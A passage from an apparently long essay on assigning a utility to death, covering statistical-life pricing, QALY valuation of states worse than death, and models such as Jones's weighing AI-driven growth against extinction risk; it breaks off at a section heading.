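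It is also unclear how well these answers reflect what people want, since nobody stood to win or lose anything. Chanel and Chichilnisky acknowledge that people are bad at adjusting their answers to the size of a risk, so questions about smaller risks tend to produce higher values of life. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) suggests that the risks in many surveys may be too small to mean anything to the people answering. One person in the pill experiment switched from yes to no partly because the prize had looked more attractive in francs than it did in euros, although it would buy about the same amount.

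In an earlier experiment that didn't involve tiny probabilities, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009, *The influence of fear in decisions*) asked 50 students to compare gambles in which kidnappers would lock them in a room for different lengths of time. When the longest possible confinement rose to 40 years, 52% of the students gave answers that didn't fit expected utility theory. This suggests that fear affects choices even when people understand the probabilities. But it doesn't show that any of the students thought 40 years in a room was infinitely bad, or that they would have stood by their answers after thinking about them.

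### The price of a small risk

If death has a finite utility, we can work out how much money should compensate someone for a small risk of it. Let u(w) be the utility of living with wealth w, and let v(w) be the utility of dying and leaving w behind. If she has a probability p of dying, her expected utility is

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w).

Raising p slightly costs her u(w) − v(w) for each unit of probability. An extra dollar adds u′(w) to her utility if she lives and v′(w) if she dies, so on average it adds (1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the price of a small risk, per unit of probability:

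[u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)].

Hammitt and Treich (2007) explain in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* that this is the standard model of the value of a statistical life. The name is misleading, because the value measures what people would pay to avoid a small chance of death, not the price of anybody's life. If the value is $4 million, a person would pay about $4 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. A million people like her would together pay $4 million, and we could expect this to prevent one death.

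Rescaling doesn't change this price. A constant added to every utility cancels in the top of the fraction and doesn't affect the bottom, and doubling every utility doubles both.

Governments use this number to decide which safety rules are worth their cost, and economists use it to calibrate models of growth. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) reported that it had used the same central figure, adjusted for inflation, in most of its main analyses since 1999. Many estimates come from comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. A blog post by a statistician, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), supports the economist Peter Dorman's argument that there is no evidence that workers earn more for accepting a greater risk of being killed. If Dorman is right, we can learn little from these estimates about how much money people would accept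 for such a risk. The formula would still be correct for anyone who maximises expected utility, but we'd have to find the numbers in some other way.

### Why a finite price can run out

The price is only for small risks. Suppose a woman gives death a utility of 0 and her present life 0.8, and that no amount of money could raise her utility above 1. An extra m million dollars would give her a utility of 1 − 0.2/(1 + m), so the first million takes her halfway from 0.8 to 1. Money is worthless to her if she dies. To accept a risk x, she needs a payment that satisfies

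(1 − x) × [1 − 0.2/(1 + m)] = 0.8,

which gives m = 0.8x/(0.2 − x).

| Risk of death | Payment needed | Payment ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $4 | $4 million |
| 0.1% | $4,020 | $4.02 million |
| 1% | $42,100 | $4.21 million |
| 10% | $800,000 | $8 million |
| 19% | $15.2 million | $80 million |
| 19.9% | $159 million | $800 million |
| 20% or more | No sum is enough | – |

To accept a small risk of death, she asks for $4 million times the probability of dying, which is an ordinary rate. At that rate, she would accept a risk of one in 400 million for Arrow's cent. But no amount of money would persuade her to accept a 20% risk.

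An upper bound on utility always sets a limit like this, and we can calculate it for anyone whose money is worthless to them after death. Let u be her present utility, d the utility of death, and B an upper bound on her utility while she is alive. Whatever the payment, a gamble with a risk x is worth less than (1 − x) × B + x × d. If this isn't more than u, she should refuse. So no sum can compensate her for a risk of

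(B − u) ÷ (B − d)

or more. Here that is (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0), or 20%. Rescaling doesn't change this limit either.

This clears up a disagreement among Caplan's readers. One of them defended giving death a utility of minus infinity by saying that most people would want a finite sum for a 0.00001% risk of death but that no sum would be enough for certain death. He was right about the prices, but a finite utility can explain them too, since the woman in the table behaves this way and gives death a utility of 0.

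Even someone whose utility has no upper bound would not accept certain death for any sum if she had no use for money afterwards. In *Trying to value a life* (1978), Broome denies that this makes life infinitely valuable. He argues that money is a poor measure of death, and compares it to roses. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that a fine day has infinite value, because roses are a poor measure of large losses.

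Broome uses this point to attack the way governments value lives. Suppose a project will kill one unknown person in a large population. Each person might accept a few dollars for the risk, so the project seems cheap. But someone will die, and that person would not have accepted any sum if they had known. If the victim's name were in a sealed box, the project would stop being acceptable under this method as soon as somebody opened the box.

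As the table shows, if two people like the woman each face a 10% risk, paying them $800,000 each is enough. If we learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other faces none, no payment is enough, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Hammitt and Treich point out that learning this doesn't change the average of the two people's expected utilities, provided that the project stays the same. The amount of money needed to make up for a loss of utility does change, because it grows faster than the risk. This is a good reason not to add up payments as if they were units of welfare, but it doesn't give either person a reason to refuse $800,000 before anyone knows who is at risk.

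The limit also suggests another reading of the pill experiment. The parent of twins who was fully happy and wanted nothing more may have been so close to the upper bound that the prize could add little utility. But refusing would be justified only if the prize added less than a billionth of the difference in utility between living and dying. That is hard to believe of anyone who drives to work for a salary, since they already accept a small risk of death for money.

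### Bullets and bequests

The formula has a surprising consequence for people who are already in danger. Suppose a captor forces you to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. Would you pay more to remove one bullet if the gun held four or if it held only one?

The economist Richard Zeckhauser showed that if you are forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, and money is worthless to the dead, you should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. Most of us feel the opposite, since removing the only bullet makes us safe. If death has a utility of 0, removing one of four bullets raises your chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6, so you should be willing to pay until your utility if you survive falls to 2/3 of its present level, because 3/6 × 2/3 = 2/6. Removing the only bullet raises your chance from 5/6 to 1, so you should stop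 paying once that utility falls to 5/6 of its present level, which is a smaller loss.

Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. With four bullets, you will probably die and have no use for your money, so you give up less by spending it. If a dollar is worth less to you dead than alive, a higher p makes the denominator smaller in the formula for the price of a small risk.

In *Another Rationality Test*, Landsburg (2011) asks whether you would pay more to remove both bullets from a revolver holding two or one bullet from a revolver holding four. He says almost everyone gets this harder question wrong. Removing both bullets raises your chance of survival from 4/6 to 1, so again you would pay until your utility fell to 2/3 of its present level, which makes the two removals worth exactly the same.

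To see why, suppose your captor first tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he shoots you. If it lands heads, you play with two bullets, or with none if you paid before the toss to remove them. If you don't pay, your chance of survival is 1/2 × 4/6 = 2/6, the same as with four bullets. If you pay, it is 1/2, the same as with three. So paying to remove one bullet of four changes your chance of survival exactly as paying to remove both bullets before the toss does. The payment makes no difference to you if the coin lands tails, so the toss shouldn't affect how much you pay.

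The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, who rejects the independence axiom, objects to this result. Expected utility theory assumes that cutting the risk of death by one sixth adds the same utility whatever the initial risk. He thinks a rational person can care about the risks themselves, and so can place a special value on moving from danger to safety. For example, she might value any chance of survival short of certainty at 90% of its value under expected utility theory. She would then pay to remove both of two bullets until her utility fell to 0.9 × 4/6, or 60%, of its present level, but she would pay to remove one of four only until it fell to 67%.

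This agrees with what most people feel, but it has two problems. Before the coin toss, she wouldn't promise more than her price for removing one bullet of four. Once the coin has landed heads, she would pay more, although she always knew it might land that way. And if only complete certainty has this special value, she never gets it, because she could still die in other ways after every bullet is removed. A version of the view that gives special value to getting close to certainty would avoid the second problem but not the first.

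Another possibility is that people don't believe their money will be worthless when they die. A commenter on the online essay *Zeckhauser's roulette* thought this assumption was so strange that it made intuition unreliable. Suppose living rather than dying is worth 600,000 times as much to you as an extra dollar if you live, and each dollar you spend matters equally to you. The most you should pay then depends on how much you care about what your heirs receive.

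| | No heirs | Dollar worth the same to heirs | Dollar worth twice as much to heirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the only bullet | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Removing two of two | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Removing one of four | $200,000 | $100,000 | $66,667 |

If you value a dollar equally whether you live or die, removing a bullet is always worth $100,000, so removing two is worth twice as much as removing one. If your family would need the money more without you, removing the only bullet is worth more than removing one of four. So the popular answers may be right for a parent with young children. Breyer and Felder (2005) similarly point out that the usual explanation of the dead-anyway effect assumes that people can't buy annuities or life insurance.

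Bequests don't explain why someone with no heirs would pay more to remove the only bullet, but regret might. *Zeckhauser's roulette* gives the example of a cheapskate who is killed by one of two bullets and could have lived if he had paid more. With four bullets, he might have died even if he had paid. But the dead don't feel regret, so this can matter only to someone whose utility depends on more than what they experience. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) shows that letting utility depend on what would have happened otherwise can itself lead to paradoxical advice.

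### Selling micromorts

In 1984, the decision analyst Ronald Howard suggested the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying, as a convenient unit for small risks of death. For the woman with the $4 million price, a micromort costs $4. If she took an extra one every day for fifty years, she would add about 1.8% to her chance of dying.

Suppose a buyer offers her $5 for each micromort she accepts, as many times as she likes. The first sale is clearly good for her. But each sale makes her richer, which raises the utility she would lose by dying and lowers the value of another $5. After about 21,000 sales, she has earned $105,000 at a total risk of 2.1%. She should stop then, because the minimum she should accept for another micromort has risen to $5.

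If she instead treated every sale as the first, she might sell a million micromorts. She would have $5 million if she survived, but only a 37% chance of surviving. On her own scale, the whole series is worth about 0.36, much less than the 0.8 she started with.

The buyer could keep her selling by raising his offer each time to the lowest price she would accept, like the dealer who tailors each prize to the card player. As in that game, her chance of surviving the whole series can't fall below her starting utility divided by the upper bound, and that ratio is 80% here. So no price would persuade her to sell more than 223,143 micromorts in total.

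## The health scale that puts dead at zero

Micromorts let people trade a risk of death for money, but a health service also has to compare treatments that prevent deaths with treatments that relieve pain. Many health services do this by counting years of life and giving less weight to years in poor health. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Ten years in a state of health weighted at 0.6 count as 10 × 0.6 = 6 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

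In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings to judge whether the treatment is good value. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains where the QALY figures come from. Patients fill in the EQ-5D questionnaire, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three answers to each question, so it can describe 3⁵ = 243 health states, while the newer one offers five and can describe 3,125. A "value set" gives each state a number, which researchers work out by asking members of the public to choose between imagined lives.

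It seems we can't move the zero of this scale. Suppose a patient is indifferent between ten years in a state worth 0.5 and five years in full health, each followed by death. Both lives contain 5 QALYs. If we add 1 to the value of every health state, the longer life is worth 15 and the shorter one 10, so the patient now appears to prefer the longer life.

This is the mistake of rescaling some outcomes and not others. Over the same ten years, the person with the shorter life is dead for five. If those five years also get an extra 1 each, both lives are worth 15. So we could assign any number to being dead, as long as we count the years after death. Setting it at zero lets us leave those years out. But convention doesn't determine which health states are better or worse than being dead, or by how much.

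### Two ways to value a state

The standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to health. The interviewer offers a choice between living in some state for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise, and varies p until the person is indifferent. The state is then worth p, so someone who would accept up to a 20% risk of death for a cure values the state at 0.8.

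If she would rather die than live in the state, she'll take the gamble whatever p is. The interviewer then has to offer her a different choice, between certain death and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and the bad state otherwise. If she is indifferent, the state's value u satisfies

p × 1 + (1 − p) × u = 0,

which gives u = −p/(1 − p).

| Chance of full health that makes her indifferent | Value of the state, −p/(1 − p) | Value if we record −p instead |
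|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −0.9 |
| 0.99 | −99 | −0.99 |

States better than death get values between 0 and 1, but there is no limit to how far below zero the others can go.

Many people find probabilities confusing, so in 1972 George Torrance and his colleagues developed the time trade-off, which uses years instead. The interviewer asks how many years in full health, T, would be as good as ten years in the state. If the answer is 6, the state is worth 6/10 = 0.6. For a state worse than death, the older version compares immediate death with ten years split between T years in full health and 10 − T years in the state. If the respondent is indifferent between the two, T + (10 − T) × u = 0, so u = −T/(10 − T), which again has no lower limit.

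Both methods assume that each year in a state is worth the same. The time trade-off can't represent the preferences of someone who could bear a state for a month but would rather die than endure it for ten years. In *The Better than Dead Method*, van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues (2014) asked people to compare being dead with various lengths of time in various states, and found this pattern for a few states.

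### From −39 to −1

The first UK value set came from a large British study in the 1990s. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, explain that the shortest time its respondents could choose was three months. The most extreme answer was therefore 117 months in full health and 3 months in the state, which gives the state a value of −117/3 = −39. This figure depends on the interview as well as the state, because the lowest value would have been −119 if respondents could have chosen a single month.

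A single answer of −39 can greatly lower an average. If one person in forty gives it and the other thirty-nine think the state is as good as full health, the average is 0. The researchers rescaled the negative answers so that none was below −1. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* describes a similar practice for the standard gamble, recording −p instead of −p/(1 − p), as in the last column of the table.

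Rescaling only the negative values changes the choices they predict. The person who is indifferent when p is 0.9 would rather die than accept a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of the bad state, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−9) = −3. With the recorded value of −0.9, the same gamble is worth 0.24, which implies that she would accept it.

Newer studies build the limit into the questions. For a state worse than death, the interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state. If the answer is 5, the state is worth −0.5. If the answer is 0, it is worth −1, and a person who thinks the state is even worse has no more years to give up. *Testing "Pits" Time Trade-Off* (2024) notes that answers often cluster at −1. The team behind a 2017 value set for England treated these answers as "−1 or lower". Sampson and colleagues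 think that this contradicts the earlier approach, which made the scale run evenly from −1 to 1, and that both approaches are arbitrary.

The lowest value allowed also affects whether a health service prefers to extend lives or improve them. Suppose nine people value a health state at 0.5 and a tenth person gives it the lowest value.

| Lowest value allowed | QALYs from one more year in the state | QALYs from curing someone for a year |
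|---|---|---|
| −39 | −3.45 | 4.45 |
| −9 | −0.45 | 1.45 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Keeping a patient alive in this state counts as a loss if the limit is −9 but as a gain if it is −1, even though nobody has changed their mind. A limit of −1 also means that curing someone for a year can add at most 2 QALYs, twice as much as an extra year of healthy life.

Even with the limit, people who fear illness more than death have an outsized influence on the average. In *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, Jakubczyk (2022) imagines two friends. For Rachel, the worst health state is twice as far below full health as death is, so she values it at −1. For Ross, death is twice as far below full health as the worst state is, so he values the state at 0.5. Their views are mirror images, but their values average −0.25, so the state counts as worse than death, as Rachel believes.

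Jakubczyk suggests giving each person's largest loss the same size. Rachel's losses are then 1 for the worst state and 0.5 for death, while Ross's are 0.5 for the worst state and 1 for death. Each loss averages 0.75 across the two people, so the worst state is as bad as death. When he applied this method to Polish data on the newer questionnaire, the value of the worst state rose from −0.41 to −0.25. In a model that allowed for answers cut off at −1, it rose from −0.45 to −0.11.

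His method treats the two friends more evenly, but it still requires assuming that Rachel's largest loss matters as much as Ross's, and we can't infer that from their preferences among gambles.

### How many states are worse than death

Value sets differ widely in how many health states they place below zero. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) counts 84 such states in the first UK set and reports shares ranging from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found far fewer in England using the newer questionnaire. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest UK set, which NICE has used since 27 August 2026.

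| Value set | People asked | Value of worst state | States below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990s | about 3,000 | −0.594 | 84 of 243 (34.6%) |
| England, 2017 | 996 | −0.285 | 5.1% of 3,125 |
| UK, 2026 | 1,200 | −0.567 | roughly 13% of 3,125 |
| Sweden, own health | about 45,000 | 0.34 | none |

The 13% is an estimate. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the values in the newest set have a mean of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084. A bell curve with that mean and variance has about 13% of its area below zero. The same calculation gives 33% for the set from the 1990s, which is close to that set's true figure.

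The Swedish study asked people to value their current state, while the others asked people to imagine being ill. Schneider argues that healthy people overestimate how bad illness is, because they think about what they would lose and forget what would stay the same. The sickest people may have been unable to take part in the Swedish survey, so it doesn't prove that no state is worse than death. But *People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value set* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) also found that many Swedes aged 65 and over whose health scored below zero on the UK scale described their well-being as fair or even good.

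Few people are in states valued below zero at any one time. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, used surveys of about 7,000 adults and found that 1.5% scored below zero on the old UK value set and 1.2% on the new one. The surveys covered only private households, so they missed people in care homes.

### Longer lives or better ones

The worst state has almost the same value in both UK sets, but the average value across all states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. If the value of a patient's state rises from 0.4 to 0.6, an extra year in that state adds 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.4, while curing the patient for a year adds 0.4 instead of 0.6.

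Biz and colleagues estimated the effect of the new value set on 39 past NICE decisions. The cost per QALY of cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, fell by a median of 12%. For drugs that treated other conditions without extending life, such as migraine and psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59%. These shifts occurred because the new set changed how far above death the patients' health is placed, while the drugs' effects stayed the same.

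When a health state is valued below zero, extending life counts as a harm. In Schneider's example, the public values Alice's health at −0.1, and a new treatment would give her ten more years at no extra cost. Those years would count as a loss of 1 QALY, so the calculation implies that the health service should refuse to provide the treatment, even if she badly wants to live.

Valuing Alice's health at −0.1 can also keep other patients from getting treatment. Suppose Bob and Claire have the same disease, with health worth 0.2 and 0.4, and the health service will pay up to £20,000 per QALY. A treatment that costs £38,000 per patient and adds ten years of life costs about £12,700 per QALY for Bob and Claire, so the health service pays for it. If Alice joins the group, the average value of their health falls to about 0.167 and the cost rises to £22,800 per QALY, so none of them gets the treatment.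 If her health were worth 0, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and all three would get it.

Schneider concludes that extending a life should never count as less than 0 QALYs. He doesn't deny that some people would rather be dead, but argues that they can refuse the treatment. This seems right for deciding which treatments to offer, since offering Alice ten years she is free to turn down doesn't harm her in the way the −1 implies.

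Building his conclusion into the scale is harder. If we replace every negative value with 0, a painkiller that raises a patient's health from −0.5 to 0 seems to do nothing. If we replace negative values only for extra years of life, the total depends on whether we assess treatments together or one after the other. Suppose one drug gives a patient an extra year worth −0.5 and a second drug raises that year to 0. Assessed together, they bring 0 QALYs. Assessed one after the other, the first brings 0 and the second 0.5, for a total of 0.5.

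### People who never choose death

People seem to know whether the worst health state is above or below zero much better than they know how far it is from zero. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (2025), 220 people said on two occasions whether they would rather be dead or in the worst state on another health questionnaire. Both times, 117 chose being dead and 69 chose the worst state, which suggests that some people rank no health state below death. Only 34 changed their minds. But the numbers they gave for how much better or worse the state was than death agreed poorly between the two occasions.

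The time trade-off can easily represent the people who always choose to live if they would give up some years for better health. All their values are positive, and death is at the bottom of their scale. Others refuse to give up any time, so the method gives every state a value of 1, as if they thought agony was as good as full health. They might instead put length of life above everything else and use health only to break ties, like the person who gave up her friends and her work to avoid tiny risks of death.

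Another kind of study, the discrete choice experiment, shows people pairs of health states and infers values from how often they choose each one. If someone never chooses death, we can't tell from her answers whether she thinks it is slightly worse than the worst state or a million times worse. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues warn in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments for use as QALYs* (2008) that such people violate the assumptions of the statistical models, which may then put death in the wrong place on the scale.

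The answers also depend on beliefs that have little to do with health. Van Hoorn and colleagues found that the odds of preferring a health state to being dead were about four times as high for religious people. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, an Irish study, also found that people's beliefs affect which states they consider worse than death. Many researchers have responded by leaving out awkward answers. Sampson and colleagues cite a review in which 36 of 66 valuation studies excluded people because of how they treated death in their answers.

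### Does the scale need death?

Sampson and colleagues think interviewers should stop asking about death. They trace the practice of scoring death as zero to a 1970 health index that measured how well people could carry out daily activities. Dead people can't carry out any, so nobody could score lower. Torrance and colleagues kept the zero in 1972 but also allowed for states worse than death, and wrote that they had chosen the number arbitrarily, for convenience.

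In *Setting Dead at Zero*, Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2018) defend the convention. According to a summary by their medical centre (Radboudumc, 2018), their main reason is that multiplying the value of a state by its duration requires a state whose duration doesn't matter to us, and being dead is the only candidate. They also point out that where death sits on the scale determines how much life-saving treatments count compared with life-improving ones.

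Schneider (2020), in *Setting Dead at Zero?*, replies to a calculation by Roudijk and colleagues. A woman is indifferent between ten years in full health followed by ten years at 0.7, and fifteen years in full health followed by five years at 0.4, since both lives contain 17 QALYs. Roudijk and colleagues add 2 to each duration, which makes the totals 20.4 and 19.8, and conclude that the zero can't move. Schneider points out that the first life also contains zero years at 0.4, and the second contains zero years at 0.7. If we add 2 to those zeros as well, both totals are 21.2 and she is still indifferent.

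He also answers a textbook argument that any value for death other than zero would add up to infinity, because people are dead forever. He replies that health economists only compare treatments, and that the years after a patient would be dead under either one cancel out. He answers the argument that the dead can't experience anything by saying that people have different ideas of death. One participant in a valuation study said that being dead could be worth 100 or 0, depending on whether you were in heaven or hell.

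Sampson and colleagues agree that a dead person has 0 QALYs, but only because she has no years of life to multiply by a quality weight. They think death is not a health state, much as Luper thought the dead have no level of welfare. If a dead person could fill in the EQ-5D questionnaire, she would report that she couldn't do anything but had no pain or anxiety, and many value sets give that state a value above zero. They suggest that 0 could instead stand for the worst state on the questionnaire, or for being unconscious.

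In a later paper, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Why are QALYs 0 when you are dead?* (2024), they also interpret negative values without mentioning death. A value of −0.1 means that a year with the illness removes 1.1 times the value of a year in full health.

Nothing in utility theory requires death to be at zero, but choosing another zero while still giving the dead 0 QALYs can change which treatment is better. Suppose the worst state is worth −0.5 on the usual scale, where death is 0 and full health is 1. One treatment gives a patient four more years in a state worth 0.5, and another raises the value of ten years from 0.5 to 0.75. The first adds 2 QALYs and the second adds 2.5, so the second is better. If the worst state is set to 0 instead and full health stays at 1, the first adds about 2.7 and the second about 1.7, so the first is better.

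| QALYs gained | Dead at 0 | Worst state at 0, dead also at 0 | Worst state at 0, dead at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more years | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Ten better years | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The last column rescales every outcome, including death, and the second treatment is still 1.25 times as good as the first. The middle column rescales only the health states, and the first treatment comes out better. This gives a year in the worst state the same value as a year of being dead, although the people who supplied the values thought that state was much worse than being dead.

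Sampson and colleagues accept that a new zero would affect decisions, but argue that a measure of health doesn't have to include people's preferences about being alive. Under their proposal, no extra year of life, including Alice's, could count as a loss. But the health service would then need some other justification for the rate at which it trades longer lives for better ones. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* uses a well-being scale with its worst state at 0, and acknowledges that it is unclear where being dead would fall on it.

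## Economic growth against a risk of extinction

A health service weighs the deaths of some patients against the pain of others. A society can gamble with everyone's life at once, and the inventor of the card game thought that rational agents would keep gambling until nobody was left.

His example was the first atomic test, in 1945. By one account, some physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and burn the whole Earth. He thought going ahead was an easy decision. If the atmosphere burned, each of them would lose about 30 years of life, but they would lose the same 30 years if their enemies killed them in the war, which was much more likely.

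If someone takes a risk of this size once a century, the expected time until life ends is 100 ÷ 0.000003 years, or about 33.3 million years. (He mistakenly wrote 33.8 million.) He estimated that only about 2,000 years remain if each century contains twice as many dangerous decisions as the one before.

Ordinary improvements can justify much larger risks. Let the end of everything have a utility of 0 and the present world a utility of 1. An invention that would raise the 1 to 1.01 is worth a risk p of ending everything if

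(1 − p) × 1.01 > 1,

which is true whenever p is below about 0.99%.

He noticed that an agent could avoid this by giving the end of everything a negative utility. If that utility is −9, the highest risk the agent will accept falls to about 0.1%. But the invention is now a smaller improvement compared with what is at stake, like the dealer's small prize in the card game. The agent still accepts some risk for it, so the world still ends if similar offers keep coming.

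Some other people in the 2009 discussion doubted that the risk would stay the same, since life should become harder to destroy as it spreads to other stars. If the risk halved every century, the total over all time would be about six in a million. But he had already suggested that weapons might reach further too, and that one disaster might set off another. So whether rational agents would end the world depends on a forecast about technology as well as on the value of extinction.

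Another objection was that his agents look no further than their next decision. Suppose we could have a thousand more equally good centuries. An invention that makes only the next one 1% better adds 0.001% to the total, so it justifies a risk of about 0.001%. This objection works for smaller iPods and better graphics in video games, which were among his examples, but not for discoveries that improve every later century, because a permanent gain of 1% still justifies a risk of 0.99%.

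The physicists' decision also looks easy only if they didn't care what happened to their children and grandchildren. For an agent that cares only about its own future, extinction is no worse than its own death. Anyone who cares about other people should give extinction a much lower utility than their own death.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen describes a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asks whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing.

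Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. His only serious objection to the bet was that the second Earth might not double the value of the world if people from the first would have settled it anyway. When Cowen suggested that repeated bets would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that they might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

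Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected number is about 1.22, but there is only a 0.12% chance that anything is left.

The margin is so small that the bet is worth taking only if value is almost exactly proportional to the number of Earths. If two Earths are worth less than about 1.96 times as much as one, he should refuse. He should also refuse if one Earth is worth 1, two are worth 2, and the end of the world is worth less than about −0.04. But better odds would make the bet attractive again, and someone who values each extra Earth as much as the last has no reason to stop betting.

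### A constant for being alive

Economists who study growth usually assume that people care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. One common utility function is −1/c, where c is a person's yearly consumption. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises utility from −1 to −0.5, and doubling it again raises utility only to −0.25. The negative numbers don't matter as long as everyone in the model stays alive. But if people can die and death has a utility of 0, death has a higher utility than any life, no matter how much the person consumes.

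Modellers fix this by adding a constant to the utility of being alive and leaving death at 0. The economists Hall and Jones (2007) did so in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, arguing that a third car adds little to a rich person's life, whereas another year to enjoy what she has is as valuable as ever. They concluded that a society should spend a growing share of its income on health as it gets richer, and projected that the best share would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century.

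Adding this constant is not a rescaling, because the utility of death doesn't change. We can't learn the constant's size from how people save or invest, so modellers estimate it from what people pay to reduce small risks of death.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. Each year is therefore worth $250,000, or about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. If we set that average at 1 and write utility as a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption, the constant must be 7 to match this value of life. A year of life today then has a utility of 7 − 1 = 6, and an extra 1% of consumption adds about 0.01, so a year of life is worth six years' consumption. If utility is logarithmic instead, the same value of life gives 6 + ln c.

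These two functions imply almost the same choices about small risks, but very different answers to how much risk of extinction we should accept to become richer.

| Consumption if we survive | Highest acceptable risk with 7 − 1/c | Highest acceptable risk with 6 + ln c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| 10 times | 13.0% | 27.7% |
| 403 times | 14.3% | 50% |
| 1 million times | 14.3% | 69.7% |
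| Unlimited | 14.3% | Any risk below 100% |

If utility is 7 − 1/c, the present year is worth 6 and the best possible year is worth 7, so even unlimited consumption can't justify a risk above one in seven. The woman who wouldn't accept a 20% risk of death for any sum had the same kind of limit. If utility is 6 + ln c, a 403-fold rise in consumption doubles utility from 6 to 12 and justifies a risk of one in two. Even a 99% risk could be justified by a finite rise in consumption, by a factor of about 10²⁵⁸.

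The constant is based on what people with average American incomes pay for safety, and it gives absurd results for much poorer people. When consumption falls below a seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/c is negative, which implies that people this poor would be better off dead. Many people live on less than this and very much want to go on living. With 6 + ln c, the threshold is about $100 a year.

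### Growth with a yearly risk of extinction

Jones uses these functions to ask how long we should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill us all. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. We choose how many years' worth of growth and risk to accept, and all of it happens at once. If we survive, we keep the new level of consumption forever.

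Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10%. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. We should stop when it is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the gain from growth.

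| Utility of a year | Years of AI growth | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The other two utility functions have an upper bound, and under them a year of life becomes worth ten times yearly consumption after only a few years of growth.

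If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, we should never turn the AI on, whichever function we use. In the first year, the risk would be equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption, while the AI would add only 10%. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration, so we can't use the results to decide whether to build anything. But doubling the risk, whose true value nobody knows, can change the answer from forty years to none.

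The answer depends on how rich people are, but not on how many there are or how long the future is. Doubling the population doubles both the number who could die and the number who could get richer. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption, so she should be much more willing to take the gamble than someone with average consumption.

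This model also assumes no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model and finds that ordinary growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden also considers pausing AI development, and corrected that part in 2025 after finding an error in the code. The corrected results support a pause in some cases where the original ones didn't.

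Jones includes ordinary growth in his second model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited immediately, but AI also poses a single risk of extinction at the start. The model discounts later years, so the whole future counts for as much as 50 years would without discounting.

With the utility function 7 − 1/c and unlimited consumption, the highest acceptable risk is now 7.1%, half of the one in seven we found before, because ordinary growth would give people much of the benefit anyway. Ordinary growth gradually raises the utility of a year from 6 towards 7, with a discounted average of 6.5. Unlimited consumption raises that average to 7, a gain of 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ 7 is about 7.1%.

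### When the prize is longer life

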